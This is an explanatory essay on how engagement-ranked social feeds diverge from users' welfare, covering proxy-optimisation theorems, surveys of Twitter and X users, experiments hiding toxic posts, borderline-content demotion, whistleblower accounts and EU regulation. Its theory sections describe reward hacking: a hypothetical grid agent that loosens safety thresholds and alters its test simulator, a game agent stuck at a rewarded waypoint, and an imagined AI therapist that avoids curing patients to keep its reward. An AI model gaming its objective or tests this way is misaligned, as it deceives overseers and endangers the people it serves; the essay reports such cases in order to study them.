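information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D

Attainability is such a system's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, grows as the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal falls further below the threshold. Low attainability raises the requirement because any single good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is achievable.

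The minimum depends on the numbers chosen. With a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary-goal result of 0.01 (including the paper's allowance for variation) and an attainability of one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which any company could supply. Marklund and colleagues arrive at a prohibitive amount by guessing, for illustration, that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the goal would need to cover perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would probably still be very large.

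One example is an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its goal is to keep the number of outages low and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce the count by loosening the thresholds and pass the tests by altering the simulator. Both changes make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

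This adds to the older model by showing that a limit on how bad things can get doesn't remove the danger. But the argument applies more to powerful agents than to feeds, because the system in the theorem has an accurate model of its environment and can choose the best available policy, whereas a recommender mostly chooses among posts that people have already written.

### When optimisation stops early

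Both theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that optimises its proxy as far as it can, but real systems often stop sooner. In the four-factor feed, stopping at any point before (7, 7, 1, 1) leaves people better off than they were at the start.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty for straying from the ignorant baseline policy, so that weaker optimisation of the goal keeps the system closer to that policy. Some combination of goal and optimisation strength then beats the baseline, however little information about people's preferences the designer is allowed to give. The result requires a mild condition, that some of the best ignorant policies turn out better than others. Developers of language models already do something similar when they keep a model close to its earlier version during training or stop training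 early.

The law guarantees that a safe amount of optimisation exists but doesn't locate it. In the feed example the best stopping point is (5, 5, 5, 5), and only someone who measures diversity and well-being can tell that the feed has reached it. Stopping early also gives up whatever value a stronger system could have produced. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine other remedies, which hold the omitted factors steady or let people revise the goal along the way.)

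Another way to limit optimisation is to set a target instead of a maximum. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* accepts that Russell's remark is probably true when a system pushes a variable to unusual values, but questions it when the variable only has to reach a plausible level. In the two-factor example, an engagement target of 2 would stop the system at the best possible state, while a target of 6 would take it to (6, −2). YouTube's goal of one billion hours a day was formally a target, but so far above the existing level that pursuing it would have been the same as maximising for about four years.

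*AGI is likely to be cautious*, another forum post, objects that extreme values are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly. Uncertainty may well deter a recommender from changes that might reduce watch time. But uncertainty about an omitted factor such as safety does not make the recommender cautious, because its score does not fall if safety collapses.

### When the proxy rewards a step on the way

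The model assumes that everything the proxy includes is worth having. Engagement may not be, since people often want it only as a sign of something else or a means to it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that when a means is treated as an end, a goal can fail badly even if it omits nothing.

Their example has three states. In the first, the system earns nothing and has a small chance of moving on at each step. In the second, which it must pass through to reach the third, it loses 1 point. The third is the real goal and gives a large reward, after which the system returns to the first state. If the reward is 100 points and the chance of moving on is 1%, a system that always continues to the goal earns an average of 0.97 points per step.

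Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the middle stage 5 points because reaching it is a sign of progress. Under this mistaken goal, staying there forever scores 5 per step, while moving on scores only about 1.03. The system stays, and its average on the true goal is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion like this is enough to cause this failure if the reward is large and the wait is long. Their proof covers only this three-state example, but they cite earlier research in which a system got stuck this way. It was playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

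They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Good sessions often get a patient to resist a compulsion for a short time, so the therapist might learn to produce short successes repeatedly without curing anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming and the reward would end. A feed scored on watch time could fail in the same way, because a user who keeps nearly finding what they want may scroll for longer than one who finds it and closes the app.

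## Why people engage with posts they do not value

Engagement ranking treats what users do as evidence of what they want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that trusts behaviour to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest keeps emptying it. The host can't tell from watching the bowl whether the guest loves chips or is hoping that the host will take them away.

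Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a platform's operators only want its users to be happy, and show that the platform can still make them worse off if the operators judge users' happiness by their behaviour.

### Two selves in one session

In one model, a user goes through posts one at a time, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current post. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on an accurate estimate of how a session usually goes.

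The model has four parameters:

- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.

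While the reflective self is interested, each post leaves the user better off by v − W on average. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, posts are worth nothing to the reflective self and each one costs W in lost time, but the user can leave only when a post fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The unwanted phase lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average. Adding the two phases gives

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

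welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If welfare would be negative, the user never opens the app, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that W is 1 and v is 3, so that an interesting post is worth three times the alternative. The numbers are invented.

| Feed | p | q | Posts seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to put down | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
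| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Too hard | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Raising q to 0.9 and raising p to 0.83 each double the length of the session, but the first change doubles the user's welfare and the second halves it. A company that tested both changes and compared session lengths would measure the same improvement from each.

If the company keeps raising p, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. The longest average session is 15 posts, at a p of about 0.91, and it leaves the user with zero welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same is true of the longest average session for any starting values, as long as only p changes and the user had some reason to visit at the start. The freedom to quit protects users from a net loss only if they judge their sessions correctly. Even then, a platform that maximises session length will reduce their welfare to zero.

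Posts that are hard to put down can also be better posts. Suppose v rises with p, with v = 3 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, the user sees 6 posts and has a welfare of 11, slightly more than at the start. Welfare then falls as p rises further, and reaches zero when the average session is about 19 posts. So engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to a point, as in the feed with four factors.

The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes that every post in a session comes from the same unchanging mix and that the platform looks only at session length, whereas real companies record much more. Kleinberg and colleagues mention experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some were happier, as one would expect if real feeds were near the bottom of the table. But somebody has to ask the users of a particular feed to find out whether it shows them posts they don't want.

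### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Some took part more than once, and together they completed the survey 1,730 times. Each time, a browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

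The chronological tweets show what users would get from their own choice of accounts. Comparing them with the ranked feed isn't enough to tell whether ranking gives users what they want. Someone might follow a commentator and like the commentator's angriest tweets best, in which case a feed that picked out those tweets would be serving that person's preferences. The researchers therefore also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown.

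The table gives the effect of engagement ranking in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each answer varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
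| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets in the engagement feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the engagement feed, reasoning that platforms keep whatever brings people back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

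Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those in the engagement feed, so their behaviour was some guide to what they wanted. For political tweets, their behaviour suggested the opposite of what they wanted, even though Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement feed.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers of yes, indifferent or no, and kept the top ten. The tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement feed. However, the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side became rarer, but hostility towards the other side stayed about as common. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two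 feeds.

Asking people what they want therefore measures their wants better, but can still leave political hostility out of the ranking. To greatly reduce hostile content without showing people more of their own side, the researchers had to add hostility as a tiebreaker, ranking the less hostile of two equally wanted tweets higher.

The pool of tweets limits what we can conclude from the re-ranking. Engagement ranking had chosen about half of them, so the pool may have held few civil tweets from the other side that users would have welcomed. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Since they gave their views of each side right after reading a tweet, their answers don't show whether any change lasted.

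### Values and replies on X

The study of replies on X that 404 Media reported, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared users' feeds with a broader measure of what they want, the values they hold in general. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked how important each participant considered 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A browser extension collected each participant's "For You" feed and posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model trained on human ratings scored the values each post expressed.

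The researchers then identified the posts from followed accounts that X had amplified, meaning X was more likely to put them in the "For You" feed. They compared the ranking of values in those posts with each participant's own ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings had the same order, −1 that one reversed the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

The average correlation was 0.302 for everything that the followed accounts posted and −0.150 for what X amplified. People therefore tend to follow accounts that share their values, but X was more likely to select the posts from those accounts that clashed with users' values. The effect is modest, but it fits an experiment reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025). When users re-ranked their feeds by their own values, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

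The clash was stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A second study by the same team found −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans, so X's selection was close to neutral for Republicans in both studies. Participants in the first study had not noticed the poor fit. Their impressions of what X promoted implied a small positive correlation with their values, even among Democrats.

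To explain the clash, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X over the following 24 hours. People in both parties tended to like and repost posts that suited their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies had almost no correlation with values (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans), which suggests that people often reply to object. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, overstates this when it describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which fitted people's values, made up 93% of the recorded engagement.

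The remaining 6.8% were replies, which could still matter a great deal because the ranking algorithm weights them heavily. The researchers suspect a feedback loop in which Democrats argue with posts and then see more posts to argue with.

There is much less evidence for this loop than for the clash. The study recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies. Participants wrote them after the extension had collected their feeds, so the replies can't have shaped those feeds and can only serve as a proxy for earlier habits. Nobody tested the effect of changing the weight on replies, and the researchers acknowledge that their explanation still needs a causal test.

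The partisan difference could also arise without any replies. X was more likely to amplify posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and less likely to amplify posts about caring for others. If it did this for everyone, the posts it selected would presumably suit Republicans better whatever Democrats did. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be quicker to engage with posts they disagree with. He said he would need more research to know.

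### What X changed

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied to the study in a post. He confirmed that the feed had once favoured replies but wrote that this was "no longer true". He said the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response), and that X knew angry replies led to more of it. In July 2026, the month before his post, X gave the predictor "a 15x boost if it’s a friend’s post". Bier claimed that this cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its earlier level.

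Bier's admission about the cause supports the researchers' explanation, probably more strongly than their own 65 replies do, because he had worked where people could see the predictions and test changes to them. His claim that X has largely fixed the problem is harder to assess.

There is some outside evidence that X made the change. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that on 13 July Bier announced a boost for users who follow each other. He said the ranking had lacked this information, which made replies feel like a "battleground" among strangers. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the public code, lists 15 points on top of the usual 5 for a predicted reply if the two users follow each other. The total matches the 20 that Mick found later. If this is the change Bier meant, a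 predicted reply to a friend's post now counts four times as much as one to a stranger's, rather than fifteen times.

The boost moves friends' posts up without reducing the score of a stranger's provocative post, which can still rank highly when a user's friends have posted little. Nobody outside X appears to have checked whether ragebait fell, and in the statement 404 Media quoted, Bier didn't explain how X counted it. Researchers could check by comparing newly collected feeds with feeds from before July 2026.

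### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may give an answer that makes them look good or that they think the researcher hopes to hear. On this view, a user who asks for serious reporting but clicks on gossip wants gossip, and a feed that supplied serious reporting would serve only the user's self-image.

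An experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) gives this view some support. The researchers first had 898 people rate how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read news articles, and trained models to predict both ratings. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, choosing it by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal choices differed. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who would have preferred another.

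When the recommended article matched actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% when it matched ideal preferences. Readers also enjoyed the "actual" article more, rating it 4.02 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.52 for the "ideal" one. This is some evidence against the idea that tempting content draws people in but leaves them not enjoying it.

But readers of the "ideal" article felt more strongly that it had left them better off (3.91 versus 3.20). They also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service and were more inclined to use it again. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that companies as well as users could gain from serving ideal preferences. However, these results are also stated preferences, because nobody in the experiment paid or came back. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more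 likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Someone who wants to seem sensible could ask for finance tips and later report that they were worth reading.

Flattering self-presentation is a weaker explanation for the Twitter audit's results. People who wanted to look good would presumably have asked for civil tweets from both sides. Choosing tweets by their answers instead removed much of what the other side said and kept the attacks on it.

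A user's sincere answer can also reflect something other than their own enjoyment. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They reasoned partly about what other people ought to see. They also judged the feed as a whole, for instance by how balanced it was, and neither a click nor a question about a single post can capture that.

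Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is a moral judgement as much as a psychological one, and someone who enjoys an hour of gossip after work might reasonably reject it. In their model, some behaviour is still good evidence of what the user wants. The impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self opens the app, so a decision to return or quit is better evidence than the length of any one session.

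Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay with a service. When it does, the answers contain information about users' later behaviour that is missing from their clicks.

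## Platform safety and the engagement it costs

For years only the platforms could test whether making a feed safer reduces engagement, because only they could change what users saw. Outside researchers can now run such tests with browser extensions, which alter a page on the user's computer after the platform has sent it.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The American Economic Review has accepted the paper. (The figures below come from the draft of January 2025, which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised in May 2026.)

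The researchers recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American adults. The advertisements didn't mention toxicity, so people with strong feelings about hostile posts had no particular reason to join or stay away. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did. It then began hiding toxic text for 391 of them, without notice, while the other 351 served as a control group.

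A classifier scored each piece of text from 0 to 1, estimating the share of people who would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that a reader might leave the discussion. The extension hid everything above 0.3, typically in under half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap. *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (ProMarket, 2025), by one of the researchers, gives the threshold as 0.2. The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms sent, and the average toxicity of what people saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

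| Daily outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | no significant change | −6.8% |
| Posts and comments loaded, including hidden ones | −23% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Advertisements loaded | −27% | −6% (weak evidence) | not measured |
| Clicks to open a comment section | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts | −30% | −25% | no significant change |

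Participants spent about 14 minutes a day on Facebook on a desktop computer, so the percentage drop in their time there amounted to only 1.3 minutes a day. An index combining all the engagement measures fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. The evidence for that fall is weaker with a stricter method of calculating the margin of error, under which it is significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence on likes, posts and reposts is weaker. They fell by about 10% on Facebook, but that result is significant only at the 10% level, and they didn't change significantly on Twitter. People may read toxic posts and open the comments without wanting to endorse the posts in public. If so, a feed that ranks by time spent or by clicks on comments would gain more from toxicity than one that ranks by likes.

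Advertisers paid Facebook about $6.72 per thousand views in the United States in 2022. At that price, 2.3 fewer advertisements a day for six weeks cost Facebook roughly 65 cents per participant. The same calculation for Twitter gives about 4 cents. Over a year, the Facebook loss would come to $5.60 per user, or more than half a billion dollars for a hundred million similar users. The participants were unusually heavy desktop users, so the total is only a rough guide.

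Some of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, mostly on other social media such as Reddit. If only one company cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose users' time to competitors.

### What a platform would really lose

The experiment could overstate how much engagement a platform would lose if it stopped promoting toxic posts. The platforms' ranking systems received no signal that the extension was hiding posts, so they didn't adjust and kept sending treated users posts as toxic as those they sent the control group. A platform that made the change itself could look for milder posts that hold attention equally well, and it would probably recover some of the lost engagement.

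Six weeks is also too short to show whether people who encounter less harassment stay on a service for years longer. And the treated users' own posts became less toxic, so a platform that hid toxic posts from everyone would eventually have fewer to hide.

On the other hand, the extension worked only on desktop computers. The researchers estimate that it hid 4.4% of participants' Twitter content and 2.8% of their Facebook content across computers and phones combined. Hiding toxic posts on phones as well might reduce engagement further. Engagement also fell more among people whose feeds had been more toxic before the extension, and these may be the users a platform has most reason to fear losing.

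*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment that took users of a TikTok-like platform in India off personalised ranking. These users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they looked at fewer posts of any kind. A smaller part of the fall came from a lower probability of sharing toxic posts, so the gain in safety depended largely on lost engagement. By contrast, a trial during the 2024 American election found no loss of engagement, so the loss may depend on how a platform reduces hostility.

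### Curiosity without enjoyment

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment with 4,120 American adults to find out why toxic posts hold attention. They asked participants to type out two social media posts, supposedly as practice for a longer job. Everyone got the same first post, but the second came in a toxic and a milder version. In one pair, the writer said they hated Black people in the toxic version and Mondays in the milder one. In the other pair, the writer called the reader an obscene name in the toxic version and "very misguided" in the milder one.

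A link below the post led to three comments. Participants earned no extra money for opening it, and doing so took time, but 34% opened it. The toxic versions of the post raised that share by 6.1 percentage points. The hateful post raised it by 9.4 points, while the obscene one had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant in the full sample.

The researchers then asked how much pay each person would want for typing out 100 similar posts. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for 62 cents more, on an average of about $13.60, and the obscene post made no difference. If people had opened the comments because they liked such posts, they should have accepted less money after a toxic one. The 62-cent difference loses statistical significance when the researchers leave out the pilot study. But participants also rated the hateful version as less entertaining than the mild one (24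 against 35 out of 100) and the obscene version as slightly more entertaining than its mild counterpart (39 against 34).

At least two kinds of toxic posts attract clicks, and people enjoy one kind more than the other, but a ranking system based only on clicks can't distinguish between them.

### A cleaner feed and worse mental health

A later experiment by an overlapping team considerably complicates the idea that hiding toxic posts hurts platforms and benefits users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. They followed 664 desktop users, some during the 2024 election campaign and some outside it.

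Symptoms got worse, with the combined index rising by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Some people in the control group lost the same fraction of posts at random, and their mental health didn't change, so the disruption of the feed can't explain the result. Symptoms were still higher at a follow-up twelve weeks after the start.

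The researchers attribute the harm to loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. A toxic post often comes from a friend or from the user's own political side. Users learn from it what people around them are angry about, and they lose that contact when it is hidden. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics more than personal ties.

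This is one working paper about American desktop users. The earlier experiment found no significant effect on well-being, though only about half its participants answered the final survey. Still, the working paper is direct evidence against assuming that less toxicity means more safety for the reader.

The case for hiding toxic posts then depends more on the benefit to the people they attack, which neither experiment measured. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues cite research linking online hate speech to violence against minorities, and evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline. They suggest that platforms cover toxic posts with a label and let users decide whether to look, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers. Labels would spare readers some of the loneliness but would presumably do less for the targets, because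 a labeled post can still rally people who open it.

### Posts close to the line

In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg published a note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Facebook CEO regarding content governance & enforcement* (2018). In a passage that Packt Hub quoted that month, he wrote that people, if left unchecked, engage disproportionately with sensational posts. Facebook's research suggested that people engage more with a post the closer it gets to what the rules forbid, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Posts near that limit are called borderline content.

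Zuckerberg added that the pattern appeared wherever Facebook drew the line. A simple example shows why. Suppose we rate posts from 0 (harmless) to 10 (extremely provocative), and a post's predicted engagement is 10 plus its rating. If the rules ban everything above 8, the allowed posts with the highest predicted engagement are those rated 8. If Facebook lowers the limit to 6, they are those rated 6. The feed is milder than before, but it still gives the most reach to the posts closest to the limit.

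Tightening the rules helps somewhat in this example because it removes the posts between 6 and 8. It would help less if people are drawn to posts partly because they are almost forbidden, since posts at 6 would then become more engaging once they were at the edge. Zuckerberg illustrated the pattern with a sketched curve and no published data, so outsiders can't tell how much of each effect Facebook had found.

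His remedy was to keep the line where it was and reduce the distribution of posts as they approach it. In the example, the feed could multiply each score by a factor that falls as the rating rises. A weak demotion might take 5% off the score per point, and a strong one 10%.

| Rating | Predicted engagement | Score after weak demotion | Score after strong demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
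| 3 | 13 | 11.05 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 18 | 10.8 | 3.6 |

Under the weak demotion, the highest-ranked posts are moderately provocative, and even a post at the limit outranks a harmless one. Only the strong demotion puts harmless posts first. A company can therefore truthfully say that it demotes borderline content while its feed still ranks provocative posts above harmless ones. An outsider would need to know both the size of the demotion and the engagement curve to judge the policy.

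Demotion also depends on a system that can recognise borderline posts, and on the company keeping the policy. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, removed some restrictions on what users could say about immigration and gender, and ended fact-checking in the United States. Zuckerberg justified the changes by saying that moderation had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship". If posts still get more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules, posts that Meta used to ban are now among those its ranking promotes most, unless Meta demotes them.

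*Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The timing fits Meta's loosening of its rules. But looser rules would leave more hateful comments online even if Facebook's ranking stayed the same, so the increase is little evidence about the effects of ranking.

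### What companies chose

YouTube had an early chance to act on the same problem. Mark Bergen reported for Bloomberg in April 2019 that Yonatan Zunger, then an engineer at Google, had proposed a third category between allowed and banned videos. Videos that nearly broke the rules would stay on the site, but YouTube would stop recommending them. YouTube turned the proposal down while it was pursuing its target for hours watched.

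In January 2019 the company announced a similar plan to recommend borderline videos and harmful misinformation less often. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time on such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to.

That is a large effect, and if it is accurate, it shows that a platform can reduce how much its ranking promotes certain videos without banning them. But the figure is YouTube's own, and it covers videos that YouTube itself classified as borderline. It leaves out viewing by subscribers and by people who arrived through search or a link from another site. It also doesn't include how much total watch time YouTube lost, which is needed to judge how far safety and engagement conflicted.

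Former Meta staff say the company later reversed its policy on borderline posts. In March 2026 a BBC report, reprinted by MyJoyOnline, published accounts that more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders gave for the BBC documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, had worked on a team that reduced borderline content. He said a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting such posts where users were engaging with them, because the company was losing to TikTok. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said.

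Matt Motyl, who ran large experiments on feed ranking at the company between 2019 and 2023, gave the BBC internal documents about Reels, the short-video service that Instagram launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. One compared comments on Reels with those in the main Instagram feed. Bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent on Reels, hate speech 19% more, and violence and incitement 7% more.

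These differences are relative, so without the underlying rates we can't tell how many comments were involved. The comparison also can't separate the effect of ranking from other features of Reels, such as who comments there. It does show that the company had measured the problem.

Motyl said that safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to launch a protective feature, and that the team had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic". Another former senior employee said Meta assigned 700 staff to growing Reels while it refused safety teams' requests for two child protection specialists and ten more election integrity staff.

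A current member of TikTok's safety team, whom the BBC called Nick, showed reporters the company's internal dashboard. It gave higher priority to a case in which someone had compared a politician to a chicken than to a report from a 16-year-old in Iraq about sexualised images that purported to show her. Nick believed TikTok wanted good relations with politicians to avoid regulation and bans. If he was right, TikTok was putting business ahead of safety, though through moderation more than ranking.

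Both companies deny the accusations. Meta told the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that dedicated teams handle child safety cases in parallel, so the priorities on one team's dashboard don't delay them. OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, presents the accusations as established fact. The evidence doesn't justify that, because most of it is testimony from people who were unhappy with decisions and documents that they selected.

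Meta's denial also addresses a narrower claim than the one Tim made. A company can choose not to demote harmful posts that its system already ranks highly without deciding to amplify them.

### Error or choice

Leaving safety out of the objective is a design error if engineers simply forgot it, but the system is working as the company intends if the company knows about the harm and profits from letting others bear it.

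There is a fair case that dangerous rankings result from error. Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers pay little attention to what a post contains: "To us, all the content is just an ID, a different number." He compared his team to the people who build a car's engine and rely on someone else for the brakes. That arrangement can produce a dangerous ranking that nobody intended. An internal Facebook study described a similar mistake, in which heavy engagement with outrageous posts counted as a sign that people liked them.

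The same study suggests that the mistake also hurts the company, because Facebook could keep "feeding users fast-food" but this "only works for so long". If users eventually leave, a company that cares about its future should want to correct the mistake, and better research should be enough to persuade it.

However, an error is no longer honest once the company knows about it. By November 2018, Facebook's chief executive had publicly described the pattern and proposed a remedy. If Tim's account is right, people at the company later weakened that remedy because it reduced engagement too much. YouTube's decision is harder to classify, since its managers may have doubted that anyone could define "close to the line" fairly. YouTube adopted a similar policy within a few years, which suggests that the technical obstacles weren't decisive.

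*TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) reports on court records that describe a similar dispute at TikTok. Staff warned that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see, and that TikTok would profit from it. One executive wrote of fighting for months "with people who didn't think the harms are severe enough". Those colleagues knew of the harm but disagreed about how much it mattered, and improving the recommender could not have settled that disagreement.

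Most plausibly, these omissions began as errors and companies later kept some of them by choice. The difference matters because errors and deliberate choices call for different remedies.

Hiding toxic posts might cost Facebook $5.60 per user a year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would also prevent $8 of harm and earn Facebook back $2 because some users would stay longer. Hiding the posts would then be worth it for society as a whole but would cost the company a net $3.60, so a profit-seeking company would leave them up. If Facebook has underestimated what it would earn back, and the true figure is $6, then leaving the posts up is an error that good research will correct. If the true figure is $2, research will only confirm that leaving them up is more profitable, and Facebook will have a financial reason to hide them only if someone makes leaving them up cost it at least $3.60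 per user.

The time that participants spent on other sites also strengthens the case for a common rule. Managers who want a safer feed may hesitate if their users will move to a less careful competitor. A rule that binds all the large platforms would reduce that worry, though people could still switch to services too small for the rule to cover.

Treating every omission as deliberate carries some risk. Internal research becomes evidence in court, so a company that expects punishment for what it knows may prefer to know less. A law that relies on punishment therefore also needs to require the research.

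### The European duty to assess and reduce risk

The strictest duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks from how they design and run their services. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. Platforms must also consider how their recommender systems influence those risks.

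Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, and it lists changes to recommender systems among the possible measures. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This makes unsafe ranking expensive, but the law leaves it to the company to change the ranking formula.

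An assessment can satisfy the letter of Article 34 without giving a regulator much information. *Measuring Risk* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared the assessments that Meta and TikTok filed under the DSA with internal documents from American lawsuits. The assessments mostly described protective features such as screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls. The internal data showed that often fewer than 2% of minors used these features, too few for them to reduce risk by much.

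The Commission's cases against TikTok have moved from particular features towards the ranking itself. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission accused TikTok of exposing children to cyberbullying and predatory behaviour, and told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

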